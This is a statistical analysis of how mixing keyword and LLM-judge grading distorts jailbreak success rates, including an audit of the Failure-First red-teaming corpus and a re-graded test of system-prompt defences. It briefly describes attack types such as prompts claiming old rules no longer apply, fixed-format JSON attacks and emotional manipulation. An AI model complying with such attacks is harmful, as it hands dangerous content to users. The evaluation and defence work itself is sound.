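Suppose two models behave identically, and each gives 1,000 responses like those in the example. The team runs the judge on a random 90% of the first model's responses and a random 30% of the second's, and uses the heuristic's labels for the rest. The first model's rate is 21 + 0.1 × 30 = 24%. The second's is 21 + 0.7 × 30 = 42%. The 18-point difference comes entirely from how many responses the judge graded.

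Unequal coverage can also reverse a real difference between models. If 30% of the first model's responses were truly harmful and the grader error rates stayed the same, its measured harm rate would be 29% with all-LLM grading and about 32% with mixed grading. The second model, with a true rate of 20%, would still score 42% and look more harmful.

The same arithmetic can produce a false trend. A team working through a backlog might have LLM verdicts for 30% of a model's responses in spring, 60% in summer and 90% in autumn. The published harm rate would fall from 42% to 33% and then to 24%, even if the model's behavior stayed the same. If the team had also released a safety update in early summer, readers would probably credit it for the decline.

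Giving every model the same coverage removes this problem, but the mixed rate still depends on how a model words its refusals. Suppose the judge labels a random half of each model's responses, and one model refuses tersely while the other refuses verbosely. The average label gap is 0.06 for the terse model and 0.54 for the verbose one. Their mixed rates are 24% and 48%, although the judge would have given both 21%. A single model's rate would jump in the same way if an update made its refusals longer and more explanatory without changing what it refused.

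The equal-coverage problem would also have affected the 79-model study if it had pooled its labels. Its LLM judge graded responses to the same 493 of 2,622 prompts for every model, a coverage of 19%. If those prompts were typical, using keyword labels for the rest would have produced an average harm rate of about 46%. Even with equal coverage, models with unusually large label gaps would have looked too unsafe relative to the others.

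Even with full coverage, a comparison can fail because the judge is biased. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which half the attacks truly succeed against each of two systems and the judge is right on 80% of each system's responses, but the expected attack success rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. Its errors on the second system are therefore more often towards "harmful".

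They also cite a jailbreak study in which both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. The study rarely found such false positives with other models. When both graders make the same mistake, D is zero, so the bias identity does not reveal the error.

In Wan and colleagues' experiment, two evaluators ranked the same two models in opposite orders. The HarmBench classifier gave rates of 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while OpenAI's moderation classifier gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The human labels gave 4.2% and 5.0%, a difference that chance could easily explain. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the moderation classifier's difference was statistically significant.

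Both orders have identifiable causes. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 successes, and 14 of those were responses to misinformation requests. The moderation classifier flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the human labels did not count as successes. The phrase matcher, a crude keyword rule, identified 32 of them as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons, so it would have corrected most of these false alarms. Replacing the keyword labels in a mixed dataset with those of a more sophisticated grader therefore does not guarantee a more accurate comparison.

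### When biases cancel

A comparison between two mixed rates is accurate if both have the same total bias. The simplest way to ensure this is for both to have the same coverage, average label gap, covariance between assignment and disagreement, and judge bias. Unequal terms can also offset each other by chance, but this is unreliable.

A dispute about COVID-19 surveys shows how much can survive when the bias is fairly stable. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared a survey of Facebook users with official vaccination records. The survey's overestimate grew from a few percentage points in January 2021 to 17 in May. In March, its ranking of US states had a correlation of only 0.31 with the official ranking. (The measure is Kendall's, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.)

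Two of the survey's designers, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), replied in *Big data, big problems* that its purpose was to track changes, and that it can do so if its biases stay constant or change slowly. The survey's estimates followed the official time series closely within most states. The early rankings were poor partly because the states had similar vaccination rates then. By May, Bradley and colleagues themselves found a correlation of 0.78.

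The reply also shows that bias can change even when the way people are selected stays the same. In a simple model, half the population is twice as likely as the other half to be vaccinated and four times as likely to answer the survey. If these response rates stay constant, the survey overstates uptake by a fifth at every date. Its estimate is 18% when true uptake is 15% and 72% when true uptake is 60%, so the error grows from 3 percentage points to 12.

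Mixed grading can also make a real improvement look smaller. In the running example, if the true harm rate falls from 40% to 10% while random coverage stays at 50% and the error rates stay the same, the mixed rate falls from about 50% to 29%. The 30-point improvement looks like one of about 20 points because the heuristic raises more false alarms when there are more harmless responses.

Biases can also cancel within a single rate, which makes a faulty measurement look sound. On the 596 HarmBench responses in the previous section, people labelled 45% harmful, prefix matching 65%, and the small judge Qwen2.5-7B 8%. If that judge labelled a random 35% of the responses and prefix matching the rest, the mixed rate would be 45%, matching the human rate by luck. Raising the judge's share above 35% would make the estimate worse, because this judge misses most of the harm. At 70%, the mixed rate would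 be about 25%.

Reinhart and Tibshirani give a survey example of this coincidence. In their example, half of a population is vaccinated, but only vaccinated people respond, and a confusing question leads half of them to give the wrong answer. The survey correctly finds 50%, although its sample and question are both useless.

In general, the combined effect of unequal selection and measurement error is hard to guess from their separate effects. *Statistical Paradoxes in Coronavirus Case-Counts* (Dempsey, 2020) extends Meng's formula to tests with false positives and false negatives. Overtesting infected people always raises the estimated infection rate when tests are perfect, but when they are imperfect it can produce a larger error, a smaller one or one in the other direction, even after an adjustment that would be correct for a random sample. An evaluator who knows that the heuristic overstates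 harm and the judge understates it therefore doesn't know whether the mixed rate is too high or too low.

### Why a narrow confidence interval does not help

With 1,000 responses and a mixed rate of 36%, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 39%. The true rate of 20% is more than 10 standard errors away. With 100,000 responses, the interval would narrow to between 35.7% and 36.3% but would still be centered on the wrong value, more than 100 standard errors from the true rate.

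Sampling error shrinks as the number of responses n grows, but the grader bias stays the same, so the ratio of bias to standard error grows in proportion to √n. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives the same relationship for election polls in close races, provided that the share of the population in the sample and the correlation between responding and voting preference stay fixed. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong conclusion.

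Significance tests have the same weakness. The rates for the two identical models, 24% and 42%, differ by almost nine standard errors, which is highly significant on any standard test. That result shows that the two sets of labels differ by more than chance, but it doesn't show whether the models differ. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this as the difference between reliability, which concerns random variation, and validity, which concerns whether a number measures what it should. Confidence intervals and hypothesis tests address only reliability.

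An estimate that ignores the bias can be far less accurate than its sample size would suggest. The Facebook survey had about 250,000 responses a week, but Bradley and colleagues calculated that its April 2021 estimate of vaccine uptake was no more accurate than one from a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people. An Axios-Ipsos survey had about 1,000 responses per round, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

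The running example gives a similar result. Running the judge on seven randomly chosen responses and ignoring the other 993 would give an estimate with a smaller expected squared error than the 36% estimate from all 1,000. The seven-response estimate would still be very poor, typically off by about 15 points, but its confidence interval would be wide enough to show this.

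## What happened in a corpus that used whichever verdict was available?

Failure-First (also spelled F41LUR3-F1R57) is a small independent project based in Cygnet, Tasmania. In *Adrian Wedd, Principal Researcher*, Wedd describes its method as assuming a system will break and measuring how. In early 2026 its database of graded responses held 135,623 results from 236 models. The project publishes its internal audits, so outsiders can trace how mixed grading affected its numbers.

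### The query

To compare its results with five public benchmarks, Failure-First chose a verdict for each response with one database expression:

COALESCE(llm_verdict, heuristic_verdict)

The corpus used the fallback rule described earlier, so a long refusal that the heuristic labelled COMPLIANCE keeps that label unless an LLM judge has graded it. The rates in the comparison are nevertheless described as "LLM-graded".

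The LLM judges chose from seven labels. COMPLIANCE, PARTIAL and REFUSAL are self-explanatory. HALLUCINATION_REFUSAL marks a response that sounds like a refusal but contains the harmful content. BENIGN_QUERY marks an exchange with nothing harmful in it, and NOT_GRADEABLE and ERROR cover the rest. The project's strict rate counts only COMPLIANCE as a successful attack, and its broad rate adds PARTIAL. Its main rates exclude BENIGN_QUERY, NOT_GRADEABLE and ERROR from the denominator.

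Because of that last rule, running the LLM judge can change the denominator of the rate as well as the labels. COALESCE keeps NOT_GRADEABLE because it is a non-null verdict, so a garbled response with that verdict drops out of the rate. Without an LLM verdict, the same response would stay in, often as COMPLIANCE. The bias identity in the previous section doesn't cover this change in the denominator because it gives every response a 0 or a 1.

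The query's effect on a rate depends on how often the keyword heuristic chose COMPLIANCE when there was no LLM verdict. Outside the abliterated models, Failure-First counted 8,814 LLM verdicts in a later audit. Only 4,463 of them enter the rate, and they give a strict rate of 27.2%. Another 3,671 results had no LLM verdict. If the keyword heuristic had labelled 79% of those COMPLIANCE, as it did with the dual-graded results described below, the query would have produced a strict rate of about 51%. At 40%, the rate would have been 33%.

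### Which results had an LLM verdict

About nine in ten results in the corpus come from abliterated models. The audit found that LLM verdicts covered 38.3% of all results and 70.6% of those from other models. A bulk import of results for abliterated models inflates the overall figure, because it supplied 42,346 of the 51,160 LLM verdicts. Without the imported labels, overall coverage is 6.6%.

None of the 694 AdvBench results had an LLM verdict, so any AdvBench rate from the query would have been based only on keyword verdicts. This casts some doubt on a headline claim about benchmark contamination. In the project's annual report, *Failure-First Embodied AI*, Wedd (2026) gives Qwen3-8B an attack success rate of 15.3% on 59 AdvBench prompts and 98.3% on 60 prompts from newer attack families, and concludes that the model had probably seen AdvBench in training. Wedd presents LLM-based classification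 as the report's method, which is hard to reconcile with an audit that found no LLM verdicts for AdvBench. If the 15.3% is a keyword rate, it is probably too high, so the model may well refuse AdvBench prompts. But if the 98.3% is also a keyword rate, the gap could be much smaller than it looks.

The results weren't graded in random order either. When Failure-First ran Claude Haiku 4.5 over the remaining results outside the abliterated models, 37.2% of the verdicts were REFUSAL and only 7.8% were COMPLIANCE. Adding them lowered the strict rate among all LLM-graded results from 47.96% to 46.89%. The report compares the 7.8% with a corpus average of about 47%, but the 7.8% includes benign and ungradeable results in its denominator, which the average excludes. Those results made up nearly half of the batch. Without them, the batch's COMPLIANCE share was about 15%, still far below the average.

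The overall rate moved by only one point because the batch supplied 3.4% of the countable results, and abliterated models supplied most of the others. The data were incomplete, since 78,585 results from those models still had no LLM verdict, but Failure-First treated the data as a complete census and therefore ran no significance test on the change.

The strict rate changed more during an earlier round of grading. In Failure-First, the rate outside the abliterated models fell from 25.0% to 22.2% when Haiku's verdicts were added to those of earlier, mostly smaller judges. The judge and the responses both changed, so the drop can't be attributed to either alone.

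A software bug also affected which results the judge graded. The grading script fetched results without an LLM verdict from the database, one page at a time. If a page holds 100 results, the first 100 no longer match the query once the judge has graded them, and the next 100 move up. The script then fetches results 101 to 200 of the shortened list and skips the 100 that moved up. Failure-First needed four passes to finish. Stopping after one would have left gaps that followed the order of rows in the database, which may well reflect the order in which the datasets were imported.

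### Where the two graders disagreed

Failure-First compared the keyword and LLM verdicts on 4,875 dual-graded results, leaving out the abliterated models. The heuristic had labelled 3,851 of them COMPLIANCE. The LLM judges labelled those responses as follows:

| LLM verdict | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| COMPLIANCE | 788 | 20.5% |
| PARTIAL | 470 | 12.2% |
| HALLUCINATION_REFUSAL | 354 | 9.2% |
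| REFUSAL | 700 | 18.2% |
| BENIGN_QUERY | 953 | 24.7% |
| NOT_GRADEABLE or an error | 585 | 15.2% |

The project calls the combined 32.7% for COMPLIANCE and PARTIAL the confirmation rate, and the remaining 67.3% the over-report rate. The LLM judges also found full or partial compliance in 69 (6.7%) of the 1,024 responses that the heuristic had labelled REFUSAL.

The 67.3% figure combines very different cases. Two fifths of the heuristic's COMPLIANCE verdicts fell on responses that the LLM judges found benign or couldn't grade. The judges confirmed 54% of the rest, or 70% if HALLUCINATION_REFUSAL counts as a success, which is reasonable for a response that contains the harmful content. The heuristic is still a poor grader, but Failure-First goes too far in suggesting that readers multiply other benchmarks' keyword rates by 32.7% to estimate the true rate. That factor depends on how many benign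 and ungradeable items this corpus contained.

Over-reporting varied widely by provider. The last column below, calculated from the published counts, gives overturned verdicts as a share of all dual-graded responses. This share is close to the average label gap, mean(D), in the bias identity.

| Provider | Dual-graded | Keyword COMPLIANCE | Confirmed by LLM | Over-report rate | Overturned, share of all |
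|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 526 | 311 | 30 | 90.3% | 53% |
| Anthropic | 200 | 54 | 11 | 79.6% | 22% |
| Ollama (models run locally) | 2,191 | 1,998 | 556 | 72.2% | 66% |
| OpenAI | 297 | 241 | 73 | 69.7% | 57% |
| Nvidia | 340 | 237 | 113 | 52.3% | 36% |
| Meta | 467 | 388 | 198 | 49.0% | 41% |
| Mistral | 280 | 194 | 102 | 47.4% | 33% |
| Liquid | 126 | 103 | 59 | 42.7% | 35% |

Failure-First takes the over-report rates as evidence that keyword grading penalises models that refuse well, because polite, detailed refusals look like help. That may be true of Google's models, but the over-report rate is weak evidence. A model that rarely complies will have a high over-report rate even if the heuristic seldom misreads it, because there are few real successes for the LLM judges to confirm. Of the responses that the judges did not count as successes, the heuristic flagged about 57% for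 Google, 66% for Liquid and 23% for Anthropic (leaving aside its 69 misses). The heuristic therefore misread Liquid's harmless responses at least as often as Google's, and Anthropic's much less often than either.

The last column is also the better guide to mixed rates. Using only keyword labels for these responses would have overstated Anthropic's rate by about 22 points and Liquid's by about 35, even though Anthropic has the higher over-report rate. These figures may not hold for responses without an LLM verdict because the dual-graded set is not a random sample, as the project acknowledges.

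The gap can be far larger for a single type of attack. Failure-First (2026) sent five newer models prompts claiming that the date was far in the future and the old rules no longer applied. The heuristic counted 86.0% of 498 responses as successes, while an LLM judge counted 1.4%.

### Why kappa was 0.126 and also 0.834

Cohen's kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond what chance would produce. If pₒ is the share of responses on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept its own mix of labels but handed them out at random, then

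κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Of the 4,875 dual-graded results, 3,218 had an LLM verdict in one of the four categories that count towards the rates. The graders agreed on 50.1% of these, against 31.7% expected by chance, so kappa was (0.501 − 0.317) / (1 − 0.317), or 0.27.

Failure-First usually cites a kappa of 0.126 (95% interval 0.108 to 0.145), from 1,989 results that exclude abliterated models. Its grading audit also reports a kappa of 0.834 on all 42,628 dual-graded results. The audit attributes the higher value to the abliterated models in the larger set, on which "both graders trivially agree".

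Skewed labels don't fully explain the high kappa values. If both graders labelled almost everything COMPLIANCE, chance agreement would be close to 1, and kappa could be low even though the graders hardly ever disagreed. *Failure-First Evaluation of Embodied AI Safety* (Wedd, 2026) reports in a footnote that, for 37,396 results from abliterated models, both verdicts came from the same classifier during the bulk import. Including these results in one subset raised kappa from 0.057 to 0.964, so the high values mostly measure a classifier's agreement with itself.

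The imported labels also lower the measured disagreement between the graders. In its comparison with public benchmarks, Failure-First reported that the LLM verdict overturned a keyword COMPLIANCE in 7.7% of dual-graded results. Without the imports, the same count is 63% of the remaining 4,875 results. The annual report makes a related error when it estimates that heuristics overcount by a factor of between 2 and 84. The upper figure is the ratio of the heuristic's 3,269 overcounts to its 39 undercounts, which does not measure how much a rate is inflated.

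The abliterated models are less predictable than the project assumed when it left most of their results without an LLM verdict. Subtracting the published counts for other models shows that the abliterated ones comply at least in part about 92% of the time (the broad rate), but fully only 51% of the time (the strict rate). In the dual-graded results that count towards the rates, the heuristic never used the label PARTIAL. If it treats abliterated models the same way, using it where LLM verdicts are missing would sharply inflate their strict rate but leave their broad rate roughly right.

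### A reversed conclusion about defences

In March 2026, Failure-First tested whether safety instructions in the system prompt protect models against adversarial prompts. It ran ten attack scenarios on three models under four conditions: no defence, a one-line safety instruction, a framework of five rules, and a description of common attacks to watch for. The keyword heuristic graded the 120 responses first, and then Claude Haiku 4.5 graded them.

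| Defence | Keyword success rate | LLM success rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| One-line instruction | 40.0% | 6.7% | 33.3 |
| Five rules | 40.0% | 3.3% | 36.7 |
| Description of attacks | 30.0% | 6.7% | 23.3 |

The project had announced "first evidence that system-prompt defenses don't work" based on the keyword verdicts. After re-grading, all three defences appeared to stop most of the attacks that otherwise succeeded, and the most effective defence was now the five rules instead of the description of attacks. Failure-First then published a correction.

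The heuristic failed most often on defended responses because the defences changed how the models refused. With a safety instruction in place, models tended to discuss the request at length before declining, and the heuristic labelled these refusals COMPLIANCE. It did the same when an attack required output in JSON, a structured data format, and some models returned valid JSON with the action field set to "refuse". Of the 43 disagreements between the graders, 30 were refusals that the heuristic had labelled COMPLIANCE.

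The correction withdrew three claims. The first was that attacks demanding a fixed output format succeed whatever the defence. The heuristic had marked all 12 cases as successes, but the judge marked all three undefended cases and only one of the nine defended ones. The second was that one defence made emotional manipulation more effective, which rested on a single response that the judge did not count as a success. The third was that simple instructions have no effect on a permissive model, Nemotron 30B, which the heuristic had scored at 80% with or without them.

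The correction calls this third claim false, but the new labels don't show that. By the judge's count, one attack in ten succeeded against Nemotron 30B without a defence, one in ten with the one-line instruction, none with the five rules and two in ten with the description of attacks. The model was not permissive to begin with, so the experiment hardly tested the claim. Most of the improvement came from the smaller Nemotron 9B, where successful attacks fell from seven in ten without a defence to none, one and none with the three defences, in the same order. Across all three models, attacks succeeded in 10 of 30 responses without a defence and 1 of 30 with the five rules (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.006). The test assumes that the responses are independent, but they came from only ten scenarios and three models.

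This experiment had both verdicts for every response, so the team could see the problem. With partial coverage, the conclusion from COALESCE could have depended on which responses the judge had graded. If the judge had graded only the undefended responses, the table would have shown success rates of 33%, 40%, 40% and 30%, and two of the defences would have looked slightly harmful. If it had graded only the defended responses, the five rules would have appeared to cut the success rate from 50% to 3%.

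The project had already used the original finding in other work. Wedd's annual report still lists fixed-format attacks as succeeding under every defence. In a draft legal memo, Failure-First considers whether shipping such an instruction as a safeguard could count as a design defect, and compares the instruction to a seatbelt that provides no restraint. The memo notes the keyword grading and small samples, and describes the findings as preliminary.

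Wedd's paper on embodied AI contains two more cases of mixed grading. The success rate for one small model seemed to jump by 36 points in a month, from 62% to 98.1%, because an LLM judge graded the first month's results and the heuristic graded the second's. When both months were graded the same way, the rise was about 5 points and not significant. The paper also ranks models by how often fixed-format attacks succeeded. The top three, at 92%, 88% and 84%, all have keyword labels, while an LLM judge helped grade the next three, at 64%, 44% and 36%. The model in last place, at 32%, also has keyword labels. Wedd identifies both problems and warns that mixing methods limits comparisons between the models.

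### How good are the LLM verdicts?

The query gave priority to LLM verdicts, which came from judges of very unequal quality. Failure-First audited 20 verdicts from one judge, qwen3:1.7b, and found only 3 correct. The model had graded more than half of all the responses it saw as PARTIAL, including plain refusals. Failure-First reports that replacing the model's verdicts on 20 responses to attacks that escalate over several turns raised the strict rate from 30% to 65% and lowered the broad rate from 100% to 85%. COALESCE would have used the model's verdicts over the heuristic's, since it checks only whether an LLM verdict exists. The later grading audit still found 50 of the model's verdicts in the database.

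The published accounts of that re-grading differ. Wedd's paper attributes all 20 new verdicts to DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, which had also written the responses. The project's own post attributes six to that model and says the other 14 needed manual grading.

DeepSeek-R1 1.5B labelled 12 of 39 harmless responses COMPLIANCE or PARTIAL, a false positive rate of 30.8%, and Wedd advises treating the resulting success rates as upper bounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 seems stricter. It confirmed 20.1% of the 1,840 keyword COMPLIANCE verdicts it checked, which implies that the other judges confirmed about 44% of theirs. The judges graded different responses, so strictness may not explain the whole difference.

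The project has no human labels for its main verdict categories, so nobody can say which judge is most accurate. Its only human-checked set has 76 responses labelled as either jailbreak or safe, and an automated classifier agreed with the human labels 84.2% of the time. The case is therefore good evidence that the graders disagree and that the choice between them can reverse a conclusion, but weaker evidence of how often models gave in.

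The counts are also inconsistent. According to the report on the last batch, Haiku graded 2,699 results, but the verdicts in the report's table add up to 2,899. The report also describes every result outside the abliterated models as having an LLM verdict, but the later audit found 3,671 without one. New imports might explain some of those, but they can't explain why the total number of LLM verdicts fell from 54,164 in a snapshot by Failure-First to 51,160 in the audit. The audit's coverage table also includes only 133,416 results, compared with 135,623 in its summary.

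Song and Jones (2026) explain that Failure-First's public catalogue of models now uses only LLM verdicts. The catalogue also gives a confidence interval for each rate and marks any model with fewer than 20 graded prompts as having too small a sample. Using only LLM verdicts removes the keyword errors, but a model's rate still depends on which of its responses an LLM graded. Song and Jones also warn against applying the rates beyond the corpus, whose prompts lean towards attacks already documented in public research.

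## What if the keyword filter decides which responses the LLM judge sees?

In a strict cascade, responses that the keyword heuristic labels as refusals keep that label and an LLM judge labels the rest, so R = H. The final label, R × L + (1 − R) × H, then reduces to H × L, so a response counts as harmful only if both graders label it harmful.

Because of this, a cascade's harm rate can't exceed the rate that either grader would give alone. It is lower than the all-LLM rate by exactly the share of responses that the keyword filter labels as refusals but the judge would have labelled harmful.

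### Cascades in practice

In some cascades, the keyword rule labels only a small share of the responses. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, tested five small models on 2,100 harmful prompts, many of them disguised with emojis, odd spellings or encodings. A rule labelled only concise refusals such as "I can't fulfill that request", which made up 1,687 of the 10,500 responses (16%). An LLM judge labelled nearly all the rest. In an audit, a human annotator who could not see the automated labels agreed with the rule on all 37 of its refusals that were checked.

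The rule made no errors in 37 checks, but its error rate could still be as high as about 8% (the upper 95% limit). In that case, about 135 of the 1,687 refusals would be harmful, and the overall harm rate would rise from 11.7% to 13.0%. A narrow rule can't change the overall harm rate much, even if it is fairly unreliable. It also saves few judge calls, since it caught only a quarter of the responses that were ultimately labeled "safe".

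F5's commercial testing product has a broader filter, whose refusal phrases can match anywhere in a response. A response that gives full instructions and ends with "I cannot help with that" could therefore skip the check for harm. Any phrase a customer adds applies to every test in the organisation and can only lower the measured rates, so results from before and after the addition are not comparable.

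*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) sends a response to the LLM judge only if it combines refusal language with more than 200 characters of content. A keyword classifier labels the rest. It looks for 48 refusal phrases, labels any response under 30 characters a refusal, and counts substantive responses without a refusal phrase as compliance. This design catches models that refuse and then comply, which a strict cascade misses, but it counts a long refusal that avoids the 48 phrases as compliance without sending it to the judge.

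One of Mittal's examples is a tweet in Chinese that the classifier labelled as compliance because it contained no refusal phrase. The label was right, but if the 48 phrases are all in English, as the published ones are, a refusal in Chinese would have received the same label. That could explain part of the drop in GPT-4.1's refusal rate from 67% on the original prompts to 23% on versions that included translations and dialect.

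The judge can also grade a larger share of outputs than a team believes. *Instruction Boundary* (Ling, Tang et al., 2025), a study of reasoning rather than safety, matched keywords first and sent unmatched outputs to GPT-4o. It reports that the judge handled under 5% of outputs on most tasks, but its own table shows a share that low in only seven of the 35 combinations of model and setting. The judge handled between 3% and 7% of GPT-4o's outputs and between 16% and 36% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, so the mix of graders differed by model.

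### Combined error rates

Suppose the two graders err independently among truly harmful responses, and also among harmless ones. Both must flag a response for it to count, so their rates multiply:

cascade sensitivity = heuristic's sensitivity × judge's sensitivity

cascade false positive rate = heuristic's false positive rate × judge's false positive rate

In the running example of 1,000 responses, the cascade has a sensitivity of 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.8075 and a false positive rate of 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02. It flags 161.5 of the 200 harmful responses and 16 of the 800 harmless ones, so it reports a harm rate of 17.75%. The true rate is 20%, and the judge alone would report 21%.

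The judge reads only 510 responses to achieve this. If it had read a random 510 and the heuristic had labelled the rest, the mixed rate would have been about 36%. The cascade does much better because most of the heuristic's errors are false alarms, which the judge rechecks.

For the same reason, a cascade is much less sensitive to how a model words its refusals. The terse and verbose models are equally harmful, and a cascade would score them at 16.6% and 19.0%, compared with 24% and 48% under random half coverage.

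With these error rates, the cascade estimates the harm rate more accurately than the judge alone when fewer than about 17% of responses are truly harmful. If 5% were harmful, the cascade would report 5.9% and the judge 9.0%. If half were harmful, the cascade would report 41% and the judge 45%. Adding more filters lowers the sensitivity further. A cascade of three independent graders that each catch 90% of harmful responses would catch only 73%.

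Real graders probably don't err independently. Suppose the judge would also miss every harmful response that the heuristic misses, and the heuristic also raises every false alarm that the judge raises. The cascade then reports that 21% of responses are harmful, the same as the judge alone, and its only benefit is saving 490 judge calls. If the graders never make the same mistake, the cascade catches 80% of harmful responses, raises no false alarms and reports 16%.

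Both patterns occur in practice. The off-topic reply that began with "Certainly" could get past both graders, while a refusal filter would probably have removed most of the judge's false alarms in *SARSteer*.

The 16% to 21% range is this narrow only because the heuristic catches 95% of harmful responses. If it caught only 60% because the model often apologised before complying, the cascade would report 11.8%, assuming independent errors, while the judge alone would still report 21%. The heuristic can also miss many harmful responses even when few of the responses it labels as refusals are harmful. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a paper on repeated jailbreak attempts, reports that under 0.6% of the responses that opened with a refusal phrase were successful attacks, yet 31% of the successes against one model opened that way.

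### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers face the same problem when patients take a cheap test first and mainly those with a positive result go on to a more accurate reference test. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of scans for the spread of cancer of the oesophagus. Doctors can take a biopsy from a spot that shows up on the scan, but a clear scan shows them no spot to biopsy. The resulting error is called partial verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

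Begg and Greenes proposed a simple correction in 1983. Among verified patients with a positive test, find the share who have the disease, and apply that share to all patients with a positive test. Do the same for negative tests and add the two results. With a keyword heuristic as the cheap test and an LLM judge as the reference test, this gives

estimated all-LLM rate = (share with H = 1) × (harmful share of re-graded responses with H = 1) + (share with H = 0) × (harmful share of re-graded responses with H = 0)

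Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through an invented screening programme with 500 patients:

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Disease found | Estimate if all had a biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 500 | 115 | 55 | 117 |

Among the biopsied patients, 48% have the disease and the scan detects 91% of cases (50 of 55). After the correction, these estimates fall to 23% and 57% (67 of 117). The correction is this large because doctors biopsied three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans but only a tenth of the others.

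The method assumes that, among patients with the same test result, doctors choose whom to verify effectively at random. De Groot and colleagues note that doctors often use other information too, and that the data can't show whether unrecorded information played a part. The assumption would fail in a grading pipeline if someone re-checked only the refusals that looked suspicious. Those would probably contain more harm than the rest, so the correction would overstate the harm rate. If the choice depended on something recorded, such as the model, an analyst could apply the correction within each model. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version for several screening tests, which would suit a cascade with more than one refusal filter.

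The correction can't be used if nobody checks any negatives, because the table's share of disease among biopsied patients with normal scans would be zero divided by zero. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* calls this "extreme verification bias" and gives a hypothetical example in which 82 patients each have two kinds of lung scan. Doctors verify everyone except the 21 patients whose scans are both negative, so the fraction with cancer could lie anywhere in a range 26 percentage points wide.

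A strict cascade is in the same position. In the running example, 490 refusals never reach the judge, so the all-LLM rate could be anywhere from 17.75% to 66.75%. The upper end is implausible, but ruling it out requires evidence from outside the cascade.

Checking only a handful of negatives leaves the corrected detection rate uncertain. In the screening example, each diseased patient found among the 40 with normal scans stands for ten patients. Doctors found five, which gave a corrected rate of 57%. The rate would have been 87% if they had found one and 100% if they had found none.

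Having the LLM judge most of the responses doesn't solve this. In one of Cronin and Vickers' simulations, 60% of people were verified, but hardly any of them had low test scores. The 95% confidence intervals for a corrected measure of test accuracy contained the true value only 67% of the time. In another simulation, only 10% were verified, but they were spread much more evenly over the scores, and the intervals contained the true value 93% of the time. LLM verdicts on most of a dataset are therefore little help in judging a keyword filter if almost none of them cover the responses it marked as refusals.

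Sometimes a correction is possible because cases that would normally go unchecked were checked by accident. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of an arm-straightening test for ruling out elbow fractures. Patients who failed the test were supposed to get an X-ray, and the others a follow-up call. Against the protocol, 181 patients who had passed also had an X-ray. Correcting the results with data from these patients lowered the reliability of a "no fracture" result below the desired 97%. A dataset can similarly include responses scored by both graders, for instance if a team ran its LLM judge on everything before it added the keyword filter. Those older responses are useful for a correction only if they resemble the newer ones.

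### Re-grading 1,154 traces

Failure-First used a cascade on 1,154 scored traces, which are records of a model's response to an attack. The keyword heuristic gave an attack success rate of 36.2%. The project accepted the heuristic's refusal labels, which it considered 95% reliable, and sent only the apparent successes to an LLM judge. The rate fell to 15.9%, and the project concluded that the heuristic had overcounted successes by a factor of 2.3.

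Going by the percentages, the heuristic flagged about 418 traces and the judge confirmed about 183 of them. The judge never saw the other 736 or so, which were counted as failures. If 5% of those were harmful, there would be another 37 successes, raising the rate to about 19%. The heuristic's overcount would then be a factor of 1.9, and the cascade would have missed one in six of the successes. In the project's larger comparison, the LLM judges overturned 6.7% of keyword refusals, and applying that figure here would give a rate of about 20%. Under either assumption, most of the judge's correction would remain.

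However, the average reliability of refusals obscures a large difference between two models. For Codex, the success rate was 84% by keywords and 42% by the LLM judge, while for Claude it was 4% and 30%. So at least 27% of Claude's keyword refusals must have been successes by the judge's standard, which makes them far less than 95% reliable. A strict cascade would have reported at most 4% for Claude and at least 26% for Codex. Codex would have looked more than six times as vulnerable as Claude, whereas the judge's rates differ by a factor of 1.4. Failure-First could find this only because the judge also read Claude's keyword refusals, which the described pipeline skips.

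Claude's 30% may itself be too high, because the judge counted responses as compliance if they described the harmful content while explaining a refusal, and a stricter reader might not. The judge was again DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, which has an estimated error rate of 10–20% on long responses. The published figures also conflict. The post gives a confirmation rate of 12% for the heuristic's COMPLIANCE labels, but a fall from 36.2% to 15.9% implies 44%. The traces are better evidence of how a cascade can mislead than of how safe either model is.

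Failure-First recommends checking a random 50 to 100 of the heuristic's COMPLIANCE labels before reporting a success rate. That is good advice for a dataset graded only by keywords, but in a cascade the judge already reads every response with that label. The extra checks should go to a random share of the refusals, as in the one-in-seven sample that Khan and colleagues drew. The sample should be large enough to estimate the harmful share separately for each model, or a case like Claude's could be hidden by the average. If none of the sampled refusals is harmful, the upper 95% limit on the harmful share is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so 100 checks give a limit of about 3% and 300 give about 1%.

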